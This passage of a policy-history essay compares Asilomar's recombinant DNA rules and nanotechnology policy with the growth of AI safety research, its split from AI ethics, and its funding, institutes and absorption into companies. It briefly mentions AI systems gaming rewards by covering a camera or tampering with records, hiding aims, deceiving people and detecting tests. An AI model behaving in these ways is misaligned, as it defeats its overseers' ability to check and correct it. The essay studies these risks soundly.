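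According to Grace, Berg believed the opposite, that scientists had earned trust by raising the problem themselves and accepting strict rules. Both men may be right, since Hurlbut allows for a short-run gain, and Congress dropped its bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s. Hurlbut's long-run claim is harder to establish. The 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research fits it, because politicians prohibited work that many scientists thought they could manage safely. But suspicion about the origin of covid-19 is a more immediate cause of the ban. Residents of Cambridge also already distrusted Harvard's biologists in 1976, when self-regulation had barely begun.

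Grace found that the meeting probably averted no disaster, because the feared hazards turned out not to exist. She did not fault the scientists for this, since it can be sensible to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe. Researchers everywhere seem to have respected the pause, and the meeting made laboratories safer in general, which was useful when many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes.

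Grace is less sure that the precautions, including the weakened bacteria, would have worked against a severe danger. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month. Even with the precautions, escapes would average six a year, and if they happened at random, the chance of a year without one would be *e*⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. To deal with such an organism, scientists would have had to give up the research. Grace thinks it is unclear whether they would have done so on a mere suspicion, given how much they wanted to continue and to avoid regulation.

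The meeting is also a weak precedent for dealing with distant dangers. Baltimore recalled that the participants spent little time on anything more than five years away, because they had enough trouble with experiments that were already possible.

Other fields have copied the format with mixed results. According to Grace, an attempt to repeat it for stem-cell research apparently failed because the disputes were not scientific. In 2010 researchers met at Asilomar to discuss rules for experiments on deliberately cooling the climate, but produced only voluntary principles. The narrow agenda helped the biologists agree in 1975, but a field whose main dispute is about ethics or government policy cannot get the same result by copying the procedure.

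### The cases compared

The last column rates the evidence that the exclusion itself caused the consequence.

| Case | Excluded question | Later owner | Observed consequence | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Weapons made by states | Governments, under the 1972 convention | Ban confirmed for recombinant DNA in 1980; no inspections; Soviet programme continued | Very weak: the programme and the treaty both came first |
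| Asilomar, 1975 | Misuse by individuals | DNA suppliers, then US funding agencies | Voluntary screening for years; a funding condition from 2024 | Weak: the technology came later, and other events prompted the rules |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Human genetic engineering | NIH's advisory committee, then international summits | Early review of gene therapy; edited babies in 2018 | Very weak: He ignored later warnings too |
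| Nanotechnology Act, 2003 | Feasibility of molecular manufacturing | The National Research Council until 2006, then mainly small non-profits | No agreed verdict or official research agenda; no known harm | Moderate for the missing agenda; none for harm |

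## Where AI safety stands within machine learning

AI researchers eventually took up AI safety, which many of them had dismissed as science fiction. AAAI's 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public about loss of control and had no members from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. But in January 2015 Yudkowsky and AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, both signed an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity.

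### How the subject gained entry after 2014

About five years after the panel met, its co-chairman Bart Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that panel members had felt no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist". He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since come to think that progress was speeding up dramatically.

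The main reason was that computers were starting to recognize images and speech. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason, but only if a person first described the world to them. Neural networks could now supply that description. The basic ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them before faster computers and more data made them work.

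Opinion changed after the experiments succeeded, which suggests that earlier dismissals were partly an honest technical judgement. But Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in AI on a new scale, so researchers had less reason to fear losing funding over an odd-sounding subject.

Selman doubted that AI researchers could copy the biologists of 1975, whose experiments had posed an immediate risk that containment could reduce. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the software inside them also had ordinary uses, such as driving cars. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as proven limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor the systems.

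The open letter came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that it kept journalists out and that nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) reports that about 80 people came and almost all of them signed. Conn worked for the institute, but the early signatories did include Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 panel, and all three founders of DeepMind.

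The letter was easy to sign because it called for research without requiring anyone to predict a catastrophe. Elon Musk also gave the institute $10 million to fund such research, and nearly 300 teams applied for grants. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

### Turning the danger into accidents

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine-learning researchers a version of the safety problem that they could test. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when people give a system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. They thought people could discuss such accidents without invoking "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence. In *Bringing Precision to the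 AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which announced the paper for Google, Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

The paper set out five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects three of these problems with older fears about superintelligent machines.

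| Problem | What the robot might do | Related fear |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it is in the way | A machine told to make paperclips uses up everything else |
| Reward hacking | Cover its camera so that it sees no mess | A machine deceives people to reach its goal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because nobody can check every decision | People cannot supervise a machine cleverer than they are |
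| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | None given |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor | None given |

Norbert Wiener's bottle factory would count as an accident of this kind. With the new version of the problem, a student could run an experiment, compare the result with other people's and publish it without taking a position on superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the published research, finds that the research has grown since 2016, with much of the growth in work on systems that learn by trial and error. The review attributes part of the growth to the spread of neural networks, so the paper that introduced the new version of the problem can explain at most part of it.

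The skills needed for these nearer problems are more useful against the distant danger than their counterparts were in nanotechnology. A method that stops a robot from covering its camera may also help stop a more capable system from tampering with its own records, though it may not be enough if that system can detect when people are testing it.

The definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) left out both deliberate misuse and harm from a system that does exactly what its owner wants. Amodei and his colleagues supported work on fairness, privacy and security but treated these as a different class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases to look for causes that the 2016 categories miss.

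Some of those causes lie outside the software. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, an older branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of machines, operators and organisations working together. A hospital alarm, for example, may be accurate and still harm patients if it sounds so often that nurses ignore it. Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, in which 96 experts acknowledged the need for system safety but dealt mainly with technical remedies.

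Extinction returned to the discussion in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI's progress obvious to the public. In March, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing the statement on extinction. The laboratories did not pause, but governments responded. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce, according to *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, and held an international summit that November.

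### How much of machine learning is safety research

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics (1,213). The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. At ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, the share reached 8.3% in 2026.

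These figures depend on how AI safety is defined. Silva counted research on misuse, loss of control and other risks from highly capable systems, but not research on ordinary reliability. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition and found about 45,000 articles, still a small fraction of AI research.

Nearly three quarters of the papers in Silva's count deal with three topics:

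| Main topic | Question | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How does a network reach its answers? | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Can an attacker make the system misbehave? | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Can training make it behave as people want? | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Can people supervise work they cannot easily check? | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | Does the system hide its aims? | 14 | 0.6% |
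| Dangerous capabilities | Could it help with an attack, for example? | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Can people limit the damage if it works against them? | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The last four topics, which are closest to the catastrophes that the field's leaders warn about, account for 28 of the 2,182 papers. That probably understates the interest in them, because Silva gave each paper a single main topic, and a paper on interpretability may be meant to help detect deception. Researchers also publish much of their safety work outside the main conferences. A looser classification of three conferences from 2019 to 2026 puts 101 of 2,328 safety papers (4.3%) in the same four topics. Even by that count, the conferences have accepted the methods of AI safety much more readily than its most alarming questions.

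Companies give safety a larger share of their published research than universities do. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) published between January 2020 and March 2025 were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%). The companies concentrated on testing and alignment, and published little on policy or on problems that appear after a product's release.

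Funding and staff are harder to measure, because companies rarely separate safety from other research. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest philanthropic funder. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 120 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 acknowledged its support, and only ten acknowledged the next largest funder. Staff counts rely partly on guesses. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts organisations and full-time workers, guesses what fraction of the people at some organisations worked on safety, and says that some of these guesses might be too high.

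The subject has also spread well beyond the organisations that first promoted it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were connected to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. AAAI has added a special track on AI alignment to its annual conference.

### The gap between safety and ethics research

The accident paper had treated fairness as a separate class of problem, and researchers in AI ethics mostly work separately from those in AI safety. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this separation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. They classed the remaining 6,442 papers by which terms appeared, with 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

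They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking coauthors. By their count, 83.1% of the links joined two authors in the same group. If the groups were of similar size and people chose coauthors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller describe these as links between people who work exclusively on one subject, which cannot be quite right. An author with only safety papers cannot have written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, because that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Mixed authors were 51% of the network, and the calculation seems to have counted many of them as either safety or ethics authors. The 83.1% therefore probably covers links between people who lean towards the same subject.

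Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the two communities together is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. The study left out preprints and journals, and people who never write together may still read one another's work.

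Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model placed 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. The remaining 163 included 59 that tried to connect the two fields and 32 that attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack.

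They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a paper could be counted as disengaged just because it never mentions that tension. A specialist who writes about the inner workings of a network has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in hiring. The 95.4% is therefore better evidence of specialisation than of hostility.

### Whether safety covers every kind of harm

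Philosophers have disputed what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining it as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think most safety researchers would agree in principle, but that in practice many reserve the term for work on catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The label affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. Under the broad definition, people would judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

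A broad definition of safety could also crowd out extreme risks, as the official definition of nanotechnology crowded out assemblers. If safety meant any reduction in harm, a company or agency could keep a promise to spend more on it without studying loss of control.

The narrow definition of safety can hide harm that safety measures cause. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English. Silva found that these results were published as ethics research. Only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety problem, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva's definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category, which partly explains why no safety paper named Black communities. The finding about the 254 papers is stronger because each paper's vocabulary was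 classified independently of its category.

Some AI companies have published safety frameworks, which specify when a dangerous ability should trigger extra precautions. Most of these frameworks leave out discrimination, but Silva notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's include it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics of AI safety think it takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was driving the research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. Lazar and Nelson complained more specifically that large AI companies were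 reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on public opinion with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, some about its present harms and some about its benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

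In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

The experiments tested what people think after reading a few headlines, but the critics also worry about money, jobs and laws. Publication figures offer some evidence on resources. Ethics papers in Silva's count rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept roughly the same share of the total, so the growth of safety research does not seem to have crowded them out, though nobody can say how many there would have been without it. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also argues that the two concerns can coexist.

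### Whom safety researchers leave out

AI safety began outside universities and still has institutions of its own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines these institutions, looking at online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a campus club, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and then follow new research on the forums where the club's ideas came from. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people who share moral convictions in this way also come to share standards of evidence, and that they carry both into companies and governments.

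That is a good reason to have outsiders check the field's claims, but it is not evidence that the claims are false. Molecular biologists in the 1970s also shared teachers, meetings and assumptions. Each side here believes that the other controls which views get heard. The paper appeared in a special issue whose editors argued that a few wealthy industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

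Working outside universities freed safety researchers from academic habits that had excluded the subject, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they may also have given up some of academia's strengths. One of these may be the study of people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They found that technical researchers tended to value experiments and interviews with people less than others did, and worked less often with other disciplines. Silva found that about 1% of safety papers used evidence from studying people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers.

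Some of the reasons are practical. Survey participants most often blamed a lack of time, money and access to people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so they may have missed the researchers who collaborate least.

### The renamed safety institutes

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks, crime and making weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

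For extreme risks, he seems to have been largely right. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The institute's new name excluded social harms that people had already documented and kept the speculative ones, the reverse of what officials had done in nanotechnology.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would test AI for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and would also oppose foreign regulation of American companies. *Wired* had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety"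 or "AI fairness".

Read strictly, "demonstrable" would exclude any danger that nobody has yet observed, including most of what the institute's founders had worried about. But a laboratory can demonstrate that a system gives useful advice about a virus without anyone making the virus, so the word still allows tests of dangerous abilities. The two renamings also give little support to the charge of distraction, since politicians who disliked the subject of bias removed it from both institutes, and there is little sign that fear of extinction was the reason.

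### Warnings from inside the companies

By 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from people building the most advanced systems. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

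Amodei gave details in November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had set extreme scenarios aside to get researchers to work on safety at all.

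Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible for some of the plan's provisions. A leading company can afford assessments and outside tests more easily than a small rival, so requiring them might protect it from competition. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, because they own the strongest models. A self-interested proposal can also be sound, as with the DNA manufacturers' request for compulsory screening.

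Warnings also affect funding differently in AI than in the earlier cases. Nanotechnology's supporters thought that talk of runaway machines threatened their funding. An AI company that warns of a system powerful enough to endanger humanity also tells investors that it expects to build something very powerful, so it gives up less by warning than the biologists did in 1974. The biologists could pause their research with little help from government because they agreed among themselves and had few commercial rivals. The AI employees appealed to the government because a company that stopped alone would expect its competitors to continue. Mirror life was an easier case because almost nobody was trying to make it.

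### Absorption by the companies

AI safety now has money, conference papers and supporters at the top of the industry, so it no longer faces the kind of exclusion Drexler did. It may instead lose its independence. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* pointed out in 2024 that only the largest companies could afford the newest computing systems, and that safety researchers who wanted to use them would have to work for those companies. An employer can influence what its researchers study and publish.

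AI companies have a commercial reason to favour some kinds of safety research. Alignment training makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers want anyway, whereas research showing that a system is too dangerous to release has no such benefit. This may help explain why alignment training is so much more common a subject at the main conferences, although it is also easier to study.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an essay called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Whether leaving would help depends on what safety staff can do if they stay. Their departure removes a safeguard if they can delay a release or stop a training run. Staff who can only advise may be lending the company their reputation without changing what it does. Paul Rabinow had this problem at SynBERC, the synthetic biology centre, where he could only advise.

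Amodei's plan calls for outside testing and a government able to block training, which suggests that he does not think companies can rely on their own staff. But the open letter is evidence against the idea that the companies have silenced their employees. Researchers inside a company can also test their ideas on the newest systems, an advantage that Drexler's supporters never had.

Absorption now looks like a greater threat to research on extreme risks than exclusion by other scientists, though a government could still exclude the subject by withdrawing its support. The danger is greatest where nobody outside a company can check its claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main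 claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only judge. The result is compatible with up to 28% of such papers having had an independent check, but even that would be low for a field that asks the public to trust its judgement about catastrophe.
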